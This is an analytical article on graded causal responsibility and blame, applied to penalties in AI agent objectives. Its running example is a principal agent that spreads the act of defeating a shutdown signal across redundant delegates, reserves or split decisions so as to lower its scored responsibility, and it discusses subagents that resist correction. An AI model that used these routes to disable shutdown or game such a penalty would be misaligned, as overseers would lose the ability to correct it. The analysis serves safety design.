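# Gaming graded responsibility by spreading harm across redundant delegates

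## What is a degree of responsibility, and why would an AI be penalized on it?

A degree of responsibility is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far an act was responsible for an outcome. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly asked whether one event caused another, which is a yes-or-no question. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure the degree in *Responsibility and Blame*. They started from the intuition that someone who votes for the winner of an election seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. An act's degree of responsibility is lower when more of the surrounding causes would have had to change before the act made a difference.

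This is harmless when the number only describes an election, but it may not be when a designer puts the number into an AI agent's objective, so that the agent loses reward in proportion to its own responsibility for some harm. This is because the agent can often choose how many other causes there will be.

### Causal models and the but-for test

To measure how much an act mattered, one needs a description of what depends on what. A causal model supplies this. It consists of a set of variables, with equations that give the value of each from the values of others. Chockler and Halpern borrow a standard example from the philosophical literature, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both have perfect aim. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, let BT do the same for Billy, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. One equation covers the bottle:

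BS = max(ST, BT)

The bottle shatters if at least one of the children throws. Whether they throw depends on factors outside the model, which the modeller takes as given.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign in such an equation to an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side affects the left, but not the reverse. Changing a throw can change what happens to the bottle, but a bottle that breaks for some unrelated reason doesn't change who threw. To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, we replace whatever determined ST with ST = 0 and solve the equations again.

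The most familiar test of causation uses this operation. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. If we set ST to 0, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. The same is true of Billy's throw, so the test identifies no cause, even though both throws were accurate and the bottle broke.

Similarly, suppose that eleven people vote in an election and Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11–0. If any one voter had switched, Mr. B would still have won 10–1, so no single vote is a but-for cause of his victory. Had he won 6–5, each of his six supporters' votes would have been a but-for cause, since a single switch would have elected Mr. G. The 11–0 result is overdetermined, meaning that several causes operate and fewer of them would have been enough.

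Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already proposed a repair, which Chockler and Halpern build on. An act can count as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning a supposed change to other variables. If five of Mr. B's other supporters had voted for Mr. G, the tally would have been 6–5 and voter 1 would have been pivotal, meaning that a change in that one vote would change the result. Voter 1 is therefore a cause of the victory even at 11–0, and so is every other voter.

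Without limits on contingencies, almost anything could count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl require that, as long as the act stays in place, the outcome still occurs under the supposed changes, even if we put any of the variables that carry the act's influence back to their actual values. A finer model of the bottle shows the effect of this requirement. Suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first, and add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits", where BH is 1 only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not hit. Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on whether Billy throws. But Billy's rock never actually hit, and if we put BH back to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. Billy's throw therefore does not meet the requirement and is not a cause. It was a standby backup, which means that it did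 not produce the outcome but would have done so in the absence of the actual cause.

### From cause to degree

The step from here to a degree is short. Chockler and Halpern count the changes that the contingency needs. If k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to take different values before the act became pivotal, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and an act that is not a cause at all has degree 0. In the 6–5 vote each of the six winning voters is pivotal as things stand, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote five other people must switch first, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. With 1,001 voters and a unanimous result, the degree drops to 1/501. Those who vote for the loser score 0 for the winner's victory.

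Under this definition, people's degrees of responsibility need not add up to any particular total. In the close election, for example, six people each bear responsibility of 1.

The figures also depend on the model. In the coarse model of the bottle, Suzy's throw becomes pivotal once we suppose that Billy does not throw, which is one change, so her degree is 1/2. In the finer model her degree is 1, because we may hold BH at its actual value of 0, which changes nothing, and her throw is then pivotal. One can object that this contingency is rather strange, since Billy throws with perfect aim and misses. If the modeller rules such settings out, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. Halpern holds that there is not necessarily a right model, and he counts it as an advantage that the approach turns disputes about causation into disputes about which model better represents the world. That is reasonable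 for a court or a seminar, but in an agent's objective somebody has to settle the model before the agent acts, and the choice of variables can double or halve the penalty.

An agent with a low degree of responsibility may still be morally to blame, because Chockler and Halpern's definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives that were open to it. They give the example of President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths caused by the atomic bombs. Whether his decision was morally reprehensible depends on what else he could have done and what the results would have been.

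In engineering, a low degree of responsibility can be desirable. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to gauge fault tolerance, because the failure of a component with degree 1 would change the outcome by itself. If a desired condition holds in three states of a system and one would have been enough, each state has degree 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them. Designers can make an outcome robust by ensuring that no single component has a high degree of responsibility for it, and the same arithmetic applies when the outcome is a harm.

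### Degree of blame

The calculation so far assumes that the facts are known, but an agent deciding what to do seldom knows them. For this case, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility that the act would have in each situation the agent considered possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave to each situation.

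In their example, a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen shoots a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who fired it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to be the loaded one, each has degree of blame (1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0) = 1/10.

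An agent can be fully responsible for a harm and have no blame for it. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank bears responsibility 1 and blame 0. Blame therefore depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect on people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the side effect, her blame is 0 relative to what she believed, but high relative to what she should have known, because the danger is well documented. Anyone who wrote a penalty for an AI would face the same choice, and using the system's actual beliefs would reward it for not finding out what harm it might cause.

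For an agent that plans ahead, blame is the more natural quantity to penalize, because it is defined on beliefs held before the act. In the simplest version the agent would choose the plan with the highest value of

expected reward − λ × degree of blame

where λ is a weight that the designer sets. If the agent knows the whole set-up for certain, blame and responsibility coincide.

### Why anyone would want such a penalty

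In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as shutdown, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist. A system has an incentive to resist shutdown because its long-term objective is more likely to be achieved if it is still there to pursue it (Carey and Everitt, 2023, *Human Control*).

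A designer might respond by giving the agent the goal of ensuring that shutdown signals take effect, or a rule against causing them to fail. The two differ when a third party is about to block a signal. The goal gives the agent a reason to intervene, and to monitor and control well in advance anything that might interfere. The rule only requires the agent not to cause the failure itself. Someone worried about AI systems acquiring too much influence could well prefer the rule.

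Goals that concern shutdown can have awkward side effects. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the more radical idea of giving an AI its own shutdown as a goal. It responds to an objection from Soares and colleagues that such a system would have incentives to manipulate people into switching it off, arguing that the problem is not so serious. Rules about conduct are already in use. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* includes "hard constraints", a few high-stakes behaviours that the company's model Claude should never engage in. These constraints are absolute, whereas a graded penalty would apply to cases in which an agent can contribute to a harm more or less.

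Any rule about an agent's own conduct needs an account of what the agent causes through others. Without one, an agent that arranges for another agent to block the shutdown signal has kept the rule. Under the criteria of Soares and colleagues, which Carey and Everitt quote, a corrigible system must preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down even as it creates new subsystems, and may create new agents only if these are also corrigible. Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had yet met all of their criteria.

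One of those proposals, utility indifference, shows how the gap opens. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the basic construction, in which the AI gets its normal utility function over worlds where nobody has pressed the off button and a separate "suspend" utility function over worlds where somebody has. The AI may then have an interest in whether the button gets pressed, so the designer adds compensation tuned to offset whatever the AI would lose by a shutdown. This removes the motive to interfere with the button. It also removes much of the motive to prepare for a shutdown, since the compensation covers a bad shutdown as well as a good one. Carey and Everitt, who credit the observation to Soares and colleagues, report that utility-indifferent agents need not have any incentive to avoid creating subagents that resist correction. The design therefore does not by itself discourage creating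 such subagents, though this doesn't show that the agents will create them.

Later designs do better on this point. According to Carey and Everitt, a variant called causal indifference gives the agent an incentive to avoid building incorrigible subagents, though not to keep the human properly informed. Under their own definition, the system is shut down only when it and any subagents have stopped. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, lists "corrigible progeny" among the requirements and claims guarantees, within stated error bounds, for agents that spawn copies of themselves. This requirement concerns agents that the system constructs, but a system can also instruct or recruit agents that already exist. A penalty on causal responsibility would in principle cover these cases too. None of these works on corrigibility proposes such a penalty, so its use for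 shutdown remains hypothetical.

### Agents that weigh their own responsibility

Researchers have already developed the more general idea of an agent that takes its own responsibility into account, at least on paper. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) said that an agent anticipates responsibility if some course of events compatible with its plan would make it responsible for the outcome, and proposed that agents choose their plans accordingly. Their *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) extended the approach to agents with several values. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) supplied algorithms and argued that any ethical artificial agent should be able to foresee its own responsibility to avoid blame and sanctions. Most recently,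 in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) studied "responsibility-aware agents" that trade reward against a numerical share of responsibility, such as two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction, each of which would save time by not braking.

All of this work is theoretical, with small worked examples, and none of the four papers minimizes Chockler and Halpern's fraction. Mu and Najib come closest to a graded penalty, but they allocate responsibility by a different rule. The 2023 paper uses yes-or-no verdicts. Its central notion, passive responsibility, applies the but-for test to plans. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome that occurred if the agent could have prevented it while everyone else acted as they did. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that this test can fail when an outcome is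 overdetermined, and they add another notion to cover those cases.

The best argument for a graded measure is that assigning each person a little responsibility is better than assigning none. In the 11–0 vote, the but-for test assigns no responsibility to any voter, while Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns 1/6 to each.

Parker and colleagues also prove that if every agent follows a plan under which it cannot become passively responsible for the failure of a goal, then the goal is achieved whenever it is achievable, even if the agents cannot communicate. But the result requires every agent to plan this way, so it offers no protection against an agent that surrounds itself with others that do not.

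Suppose a principal, the agent penalized for its own responsibility, launches ten delegates to act for it. Any one of these agents can make a shutdown signal ineffective. All ten act, and this harm, H, occurs. No delegate caused H under the but-for test, but each is a cause under Chockler and Halpern's measure. Its degree of responsibility is small because the other nine would have had to hold back for H to depend on it.

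One delegate would have been enough to bring about H. The other nine make H more secure, as spare components make a machine more reliable, and they also lower each delegate's degree of responsibility. If the principal's degree of responsibility falls too, a penalty meant to deter H rewards the principal for using more delegates than H requires.

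## How far does responsibility fall when delegates are redundant?

With ten delegates, each one's degree of responsibility for H can range from 1/10 to 1. It depends less on the number of delegates than on how many could have been absent without preventing H. The figures below cover only the delegates, since the principal launched all ten and its score needs a separate argument.

### Counting the changes

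Let D1 be 1 if the first delegate acts and 0 if it does not, and likewise for D2 to D10. Let H be 1 if the harm occurs. In the running example any one delegate is enough, so

H = max(D1, D2, …, D10)

All ten delegates act, so changing D1 alone makes no difference. Any one of the other nine is enough to bring about H, so D1 becomes pivotal only when all nine hold back. Therefore k = 9, and D1's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1) = 1/10. For n delegates, the degree is 1/n.

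Now suppose that H requires at least t delegates. A delegate is pivotal when exactly t − 1 of the others act, because it then supplies the last one required. In fact all n − 1 others act, so (n − 1) − (t − 1) = n − t of them would have to hold back, and

degree = 1/(n − t + 1)

If H requires four of the ten, six others would have to hold back before any one delegate became pivotal, so each has degree 1/7. The 11–0 election is the case n = 11 and t = 6, which gives 1/6. If H requires all ten, each delegate is already pivotal and has degree 1. The published two-cause examples fit the formula. In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning and an arsonist's match each have degree 1/2 if either would have been enough to start the fire, and degree 1 if the fire needed both.

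The surplus, n − t, determines how far each member's degree of responsibility falls. A team of a hundred in which ninety-one must act gives each member the same 1/10 as a team of ten in which one is enough. The first spare delegate lowers the degree far more than later ones do. When one delegate is enough, adding a second lowers it from 1 to 1/2, whereas adding a tenth lowers it only from 1/9 to 1/10.

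A chain of delegates has no surplus. Suppose that the second delegate acts only if the first does, the third only if the second does, and so on, until the tenth brings about H. If any delegate holds back, H does not occur, so each has degree 1 under this measure, and lengthening the chain does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

The two patterns can combine. Suppose the ten delegates form two chains of five, and either chain is enough for H. A delegate in one chain becomes pivotal if a single member of the other chain holds back, because that disables the other chain. So k = 1, and each of the ten has degree 1/2. Extra delegates lower each delegate's degree of responsibility here only when they form another chain that is enough for H.

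In all of these cases, a delegate's degree of responsibility is 1/c, where c is the size of the smallest group of delegates that includes that delegate and meets two conditions. H would not occur if the whole group held back, but it would occur if any one member still acted.

| How ten delegates bring about H | Others that would have to hold back | Degree of each delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 9 | 1/10 |
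| Any four are enough, but no fewer | 6 | 1/7 |
| Two chains of five, either enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| All ten must act together | 0 | 1 |
| One chain of ten | 0 | 1 |

Choosing a different fraction would not necessarily solve the problem. Halpern calls this one "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions some alternatives, but two of them would make the dilution worse. If the degree were 1/2^k, each of the ten redundant delegates would score 1/512. He also suggests, without exploring the idea, that the degree might depend on how many different changes would make the act pivotal. The other nine delegates could have acted differently in 511 ways, and only one of these, all nine holding back, makes the tenth pivotal, so the tenth would score 1/511.

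### Delegates in reserve

So far all ten delegates have acted. A principal could instead have one delegate act and keep the other nine as backups, each ready to block the signal if the first one fails. H would be about as secure as before, but it would no longer be overdetermined, because only one cause would operate.

In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler and Halpern's companion paper with Orna Kupferman, Billy's throw is a cause if his rock reaches the bottle at exactly the same moment as Suzy's, but not if hers arrives first. By the same reasoning, nine delegates that stand by and never block anything have a degree of responsibility of 0.

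The active delegate's degree of responsibility is harder to settle because Chockler and Halpern give different figures for Suzy. In their introduction, they give her 1/2 and say that the measure therefore reflects, to some extent, whether there are other potential causes. In their worked example, she has degree 1 in the finer model, which records whose rock hits. In their closing discussion, they give "1 or 1/2".

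The two results differ because they use different contingencies. The introduction supposes that Billy does not throw, which is one change. The worked example holds fixed the fact that his rock did not hit, which needs no change, so the formal definition uses this contingency. The introduction's value of 1/2 is correct for the finer model only if the modeller disallows this contingency.

The same choice matters much more with nine delegates on standby. If the modeller may hold fixed the fact that no standby delegate blocked the signal, the active delegate has a degree of responsibility of 1. If not, we must suppose that none of the nine was ready to act, which takes nine changes and lowers the degree to 1/10.

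The stricter rule is meant to exclude far-fetched contingencies, which seems sensible, but it gives the arrangement with reserves one score of 1/10 and nine of 0, compared with ten scores of 1/10 when all ten delegates act. The unwelcome effect is that keeping delegates in reserve would cut total responsibility to a tenth while leaving H about as secure.

The definition of cause beneath the measure has also changed since 2004. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) recounts an update in 2005, which dealt with problems that Hopkins and Pearl had raised, and introduces a further version. Under this newer version a contingency may hold variables at their actual values but may not change them. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, present an algorithm that finds every cause of an outcome under the newer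 definition. For responsibility they use a later formula of Halpern's:

degree = 1/(number of variables in the cause + number of variables held fixed)

Holding a variable fixed now counts as much as changing one did before. Suzy's degree is 1/2 because two variables count: her throw and Billy's failure to hit, which we must hold fixed. If each of nine standbys has its own variable for whether it blocked the signal, the active delegate's degree is likewise 1/10, and the modeller doesn't have to decide whether to allow a far-fetched setting.

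When all ten delegates act, the newer formula again gives each of them 1/10, but for a different reason. The ten acts together form one cause with ten parts, and no single act is a cause by itself. The lightning and the match likewise form one cause with two parts in the version of the forest fire example that Woydt and colleagues work through.

The newer formula therefore dilutes the active delegate's responsibility in both arrangements, although the result still depends on the choice of variables. If the model used a single variable for "some standby blocked the signal", there would be only one variable to hold fixed, and the active delegate's degree of responsibility would be 1/2.

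### When each channel may fail

A principal would have more reason to launch ten delegates if each were unreliable. Chockler and Halpern do not work through such a case. The figures below come from a new calculation that applies their definition of blame to the running example.

Suppose each channel works with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and every delegate knows this. Whether a channel works is a background fact that no delegate controls. With a single delegate, H occurs with probability 0.3. The delegate's degree of responsibility is 1 if H occurs and 0 if it does not, so its degree of blame, which is its expected degree of responsibility, is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

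With ten delegates, H does not occur only if all ten channels fail. The probability of that is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so the probability of H is about 0.972.

To find each delegate's expected degree, suppose that M of the ten channels work. Delegates whose channels failed are not causes of H and have degree 0. Each of the other M delegates becomes pivotal once the remaining M − 1 hold back, so each has degree 1/M. The M scores of 1/M add up to 1. The ten degrees therefore sum to 1 whenever H occurs, and to 0 when it does not, which means that their expected sum equals the probability of H. Since the delegates are all alike, each one's expected degree is a tenth of that:

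0.972 / 10 ≈ 0.097

| Delegates | Probability of H | Expected degree of each delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.050 |

Going from one delegate to ten makes H more than three times as likely and cuts each delegate's blame by about two-thirds. Going from ten to twenty hardly makes H more likely, since it is already nearly certain, but cuts each delegate's blame by almost half. Scores based on how much a delegate changes the probability of H would give different figures.

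Adding delegates substantially dilutes each one's blame only when more than one channel is likely to succeed at the same time. If each channel worked with probability 0.01, two would rarely succeed together, and going from one delegate to ten would lower each one's blame only from 0.0100 to about 0.0096. The probability of H would rise almost tenfold, to about 0.096.

A delegate's degree of blame also depends on what it knows. A delegate that believes it is acting alone has degree of blame 0.3. If the principal tells it about the other nine delegates, its blame falls to 0.097, although its act and its chance of success are unchanged. Suppose the delegate receives a penalty equal to its degree of blame and gains 0.2 by taking part. It would refuse if it believed it was acting alone, because 0.3 is more than 0.2, but it would agree if it knew it was one of ten. Redundancy can therefore make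 delegates easier to recruit, even if it doesn't improve the principal's own score.

### The same design makes H reliable

The rule about groups of delegates shows why keeping every component's degree of responsibility low, as Chockler and Halpern suggest, makes a system fault-tolerant. If at least c components must fail before the outcome is lost, no component has a degree above 1/c. Conversely, if the highest degree is 1/c, no set of fewer than c failures can stop the outcome.

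This is welcome in a backup power supply. For H, it means that the design that gives every delegate a score of 1/10 is the same design that lets H occur even if any nine delegates fail. An agent that tries either to lower the delegates' scores or to make H harder to prevent will do both.

A low score therefore doesn't prove gaming. An agent whose delegates each succeed only three times in ten has an ordinary reason to launch ten of them, and the scores would be the same if the agent had launched ten in order to lower them. An investigator would need other evidence to tell the two motives apart, such as whether the agent still launches ten delegates when the penalty doesn't depend on the number.

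The low score is still informative. Chockler and Halpern also apply their measure to program verification, to find which states of a system make it satisfy its specification. They report from experience that many states with low degrees of responsibility suggest either an incomplete specification or redundant states in the system. Someone investigating H could likewise treat ten scores of 1/10 as a reason to ask why there were ten delegates when one would have done. A penalty proportional to the score is smallest for the scores that most need an explanation.

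### Who sets the weights?

The basic measure counts every variable equally, which can seem wrong when contributions differ in size. Chockler and Halpern give the example of one person who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another who dumps 100 pounds, after which the porch collapses. Intuitively the first person bears more responsibility. They propose giving each variable a weight, and defining

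degree = own weight / (own weight + weight of the variables in the contingency)

where the contingency is the one with the least total weight. If all the weights are 1, this agrees with the original formula.

Their example has a small numerical error. If the porch can bear 999 pounds, as they say, the collapse needed both loads, so each person has degree 1 with or without weights, not the 1/2 they give for the unweighted definition. The example works if the porch can bear less than 100 pounds, because either load would then have been enough. Both people then have degree 1/2 without weights, while the weighted formula gives 900/1,000 = 0.9 to one and 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the other.

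Unlike garbage, delegates have no obvious weight. One could weight them by computing power, money or running time, but a principal may control all of these. Suppose that weights follow computing power, and that the principal gives nine delegates 11 units each and the tenth delegate 1 unit. Each delegate could still bring about H by itself, but the tenth delegate's degree of responsibility is now 1/100. A principal that can influence the weights can therefore lower a chosen delegate's score without adding more delegates.

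Halpern acknowledges that the modeller would have to supply the weights. In his later version of the formula, the result also depends on the units, because the formula divides 1 by 1 plus the total weight of the variables that have to change. On the porch that bears less than 100 pounds, the person who dumped 100 pounds would have a degree of responsibility of 1/901 if we measure weight in pounds, but 1/10 if we measure it in hundreds of pounds. In the 2004 formula, the units cancel.

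Weights also have to compensate for how the modeller groups things. Chockler and Halpern note that if a single variable represents the other ten voters in the 11–0 election, voter 1's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because changing that one variable is enough to make voter 1 pivotal. They say that appropriate weights would fix this. The weight that restores 1/6 is five, the number of voters who would have to switch. A weight of ten, the natural choice because the variable represents ten people, yields 1/11.

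The same happens with delegates. Suppose one variable represents nine of ten delegates. If any one delegate is enough for H, that variable needs a weight of nine to give the tenth delegate its original responsibility of 1/10. If H requires four delegates, the correct weight is six. To fix the weights in advance, a designer would have to know how many delegates H will require, and the principal may be able to change that number when it chooses its plan.

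## Does the principal escape, or only the delegates?

In the simplest version of the running example, only the delegates escape. H would not have happened without the principal's decision to launch all ten, so the principal's degree of responsibility is 1, however many delegates it launches. It can score lower only if the designer scores its acts one at a time, if the model leaves out its link to the delegates, or if other parties that it doesn't control also cause H, though some later versions of the measure allow other ways.

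### The principal's score in four models

Let L be 1 if the principal decides to launch the delegates and 0 if it does not. Each delegate acts only if the principal launches it, so

D1 = L, D2 = L, …, D10 = L

H = max(D1, D2, …, D10)

If we set L to 0, all ten delegates hold back and H does not occur. This requires no other change, so k = 0 and the principal's degree is 1. The delegates can replace one another, but they all depend on the principal's decision. The principal's degree is still 1 if that decision puts one delegate to work and nine on standby, because setting L to 0 removes the standbys too.

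Including L in the model also changes the delegates' scores. Under the 2004 measure, each delegate scores 1/2 instead of 1/10, because the single change L = 0 stops the other nine from acting, while the delegate being scored is assumed to still act. The newer formula leaves each score at 1/10.

When channels are unreliable, adding delegates raises the principal's expected blame while lowering each delegate's. Suppose again that each channel works with probability 0.3. H never occurs without the launch, so the principal's expected degree equals the probability of H, which is 0.3 with one delegate and 0.972 with ten. A penalty on the principal's blame therefore grows with the size of the plan, as a designer would want.

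Suppose the principal launches the delegates in ten separate decisions, L1 to L10. Chockler and Halpern define responsibility for single acts, and each launch becomes pivotal only if the other nine do not happen, so each has degree 1/10. The effect on the principal depends on how the designer combines the ten scores. If the penalty is based on their sum, the total is 1 and the principal gains nothing. If it is based on their average or the highest of them, the principal is penalized for a degree of 1/10. A monitor that flagged only acts with a degree above 1/4 would flag none of the launches. Adding the scores is not a good general remedy, though, because if H required all ten delegates, each launch would have degree 1 and the total would be 10.

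In the third model, the principal makes one decision, but m other parties, which it neither created nor influenced, also make the signal ineffective. Any one of them would have been enough. The principal's decision becomes pivotal only if none of the m parties acts, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(m + 1), or 1/10 with nine such parties. The number of its own delegates does not affect this figure.

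Agents can anticipate this reduction, just as a delegate is easier to recruit once it knows about the other nine. Even if nobody creates a delegate, a penalty that would deter each of ten unconnected agents from acting alone may deter none of them if each expects the others to act. One may still think the reduction is fair, since a voter in an 11–0 election receives the same one.

The last model contains a mistake. The principal launches all ten delegates, but the modeller records only its link to the first and treats the other nine as acting for their own reasons. The resulting model is formally the same as the third model with m = 9, so the principal's degree is 1/10. If the modeller records none of the ten links, the principal is not a cause and its degree is 0.

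| What the model contains | Principal's degree |
|---|---|
| One decision that launches all ten delegates | 1 |
| Ten separate launches, each scored by itself | 1/10 for each launch |
| One decision, and m unconnected parties that also cause H | 1/(m + 1) |
| A link to one delegate, with the other nine treated as unconnected | 1/10 |
| No link to any delegate | 0 |

A modeler may have a good reason to leave out a link. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. As the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only B caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern say the answer depends on the model. If B would have started a fire anyway, A is not a cause, but if B acted only because he saw A's fire, both are.

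They add that A's degree in the second case is only 1/2, which does not seem to follow from their definition. Without the cigarette, B would not have poured the oil and the forest would have survived, so A's degree should be 1. A principal that launches delegates is in A's position. Anyone who believes B's deliberate choice breaks the connection between A and the fire has a reason to leave the link out, but would then have to explain why a principal should not escape responsibility whenever its delegates make their own choices.

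### Scoring agents instead of acts

The ten separate launches score 1/10 because the measure ignores the fact that one agent made all of them. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, had already defined a degree for agents. They wanted to divide responsibility when a plan that several agents carry out together fails. Their rule extends Halpern's later formula from single acts to agents. For each cause, it gives the agent a score of

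m/k

where k is, as before, the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed, and m is the number of variables in the cause that the agent controls. The agent's degree is the highest such score.

In the road upgrade example, one contractor lays cables for the traffic signals, and a second then surfaces the road. In a longer version of the plan, the second contractor must also complete a task before the first can begin. Suppose the second contractor does neither of its tasks, and the first would not have laid the cables even if it could have. The failure then has one cause with three parts. The first contractor controls one part, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3. The second controls the other two, so by the same rule its degree is 2/3. If the first contractor was willing to work but could not begin, its degree is 0 and the second's is 1.

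Under this rule, making ten separate launches no longer lowers the principal's degree of responsibility. Together the launches form a cause with ten parts, and the principal controls all ten, so its degree is 10/10 = 1.

The principal's degree under this rule still depends on what counts as one act. Suppose nine unconnected parties also cause H. If the principal launches ten delegates separately, it controls ten of the nineteen parts of the cause and has degree 10/19, or about 0.53. If it launches the same ten delegates with a single command, it controls one part out of ten and has degree 1/10. The delegates and the outcome are the same in both cases. A designer using this rule would have to decide what counts as one act, and the principal would have a reason to combine its instructions.

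### An agent that would have tried again

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, looked for ways an agent could manipulate its own degree of responsibility. A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model in which several agents act step by step and each sees only part of the situation. Each agent has an information state, which contains whatever it uses to decide what to do next.

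They found a problem with the m/k rule, which they illustrate with an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a victim's water before dinner. His policy is to poison it at each opportunity unless it is already poisoned, so he poisons it at the first, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If he had not poisoned it the first time, his policy would have led him to poison it the second time, and the victim would still have died. To save the victim, we must also hold fixed that he did nothing at the second opportunity. The cause and the contingency each have one part, so his degree of responsibility is 1/2.

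If he had planned to try only once, his degree would have been 1. The act and the manner of death are the same in both cases, but the assassin who was more determined to kill receives half the degree of responsibility.

The problem comes from counting the variables that we hold fixed, so it does not affect the 2004 measure, under which the assassin scores 1. Under the m/k rule, however, a principal can lower its degree of responsibility just by planning to retry. Suppose it launches its delegates now, but would have launched them at any of nine later opportunities if it had not already done so. Its degree is then 1/10, although it never uses the later opportunities.

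Triantafyllou and colleagues respond by no longer counting an agent's own actions in the contingency. If w is the number of these actions, the agent's score for a cause becomes

m/(k − w)

The assassin's later inaction is his own, so his score is 1/(2 − 1) = 1 under either policy. An agent can therefore no longer lower its degree of responsibility by adding more actions of its own that would have to change.

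They also changed how the scores combine. The m/k rule uses only an agent's highest score and ignores how many causes the agent took part in, though that number may be evidence of the agent's power over the outcome. The new rule takes a weighted average of the agent's scores over all the causes, with a score of 0 for any cause in which the agent had no part. The designer chooses the weights, which may differ between agents.

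Triantafyllou and colleagues identify causes with a new definition. It starts from a set of actions that would have prevented the outcome if all of them had been different, where changing only some of them would not have been enough. An action in the set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed scenario as it really had, and to the contingency otherwise. The assassin's second action belongs to the contingency because he would have found the water unpoisoned.

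With this definition, the principal can score low under the m/k rule even without a plan to retry. Suppose it launches ten delegates one after another and remembers what it has done. To prevent H, we must cancel all ten launches. With the launches cancelled, the principal has its actual information at the first decision, but by the second it remembers not having launched anyone. The last nine decisions therefore go into the contingency, and the m/k rule gives 1/10 again. The repair subtracts those nine, restoring a score of 1 for that cause.

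### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared their definition of causation with older ones in a team version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. In each round, four players see a prize card and each plays one card from their hand. The pair with the higher total wins the prize. The researchers assessed the two players on one team and treated their opponents as part of the environment. They examined 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards, all of which the assessed team did not win. They then used an exhaustive search to list the ways the two players could have won by playing different cards.

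The authors think the older definitions make two kinds of mistake. Sometimes they count an action as part of a cause even though the agent would have had different information when deciding in the changed scenario. Other times they find a cause by holding fixed something that was enough by itself to explain the outcome. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. Halpern and Pearl's newer definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

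Both mistakes were common. In games with six cards per hand, the two assessed players take 12 actions between them. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly placed two or more of those actions in a cause. Most of these games had at least 13 causes, of which four or more typically involved the second mistake. Correcting the mistakes changed the two players' degrees by a combined maximum of 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the scoring method.

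One of their games also shows how an agent's own later actions can unintentionally lower its score. Each player has five cards, the prizes appear in descending order, and everyone always matches the prize, so the game ends in a 0–0 draw. The first assessed player could have won the game for the team by opening with a lower card, so its degree under the m/k rule is 1. The second could also have opened lower, but its fixed rule would then have led it to play a later card badly. That card would have had to change too, so its degree under the m/k rule is 1/2. The repair raises its best score to 1 because the later card is its own.

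The players in this experiment followed simple fixed rules and had no incentive to get a low score. The results show that the choice of definition often matters, but not that an agent would learn to exploit it.

### Does the repair hold against delegates?

Triantafyllou and colleagues do not consider a principal that works through delegates, so the results below come from a new calculation that applies their definitions of cause and degree to the running example.

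Whether the principal escapes depends on the weights. Suppose first that the designer puts all the weight on the cause that gives the principal its highest score, which the rule allows, and that the principal could have prevented H by changing only its own actions. Take a minimal set of these actions. The earliest belongs to the cause, because nothing before it has changed. Some of the later ones may belong to the contingency, but the repair subtracts them because they are all the principal's. The remaining k − w actions are exactly the m actions in the cause, so the score is 1.

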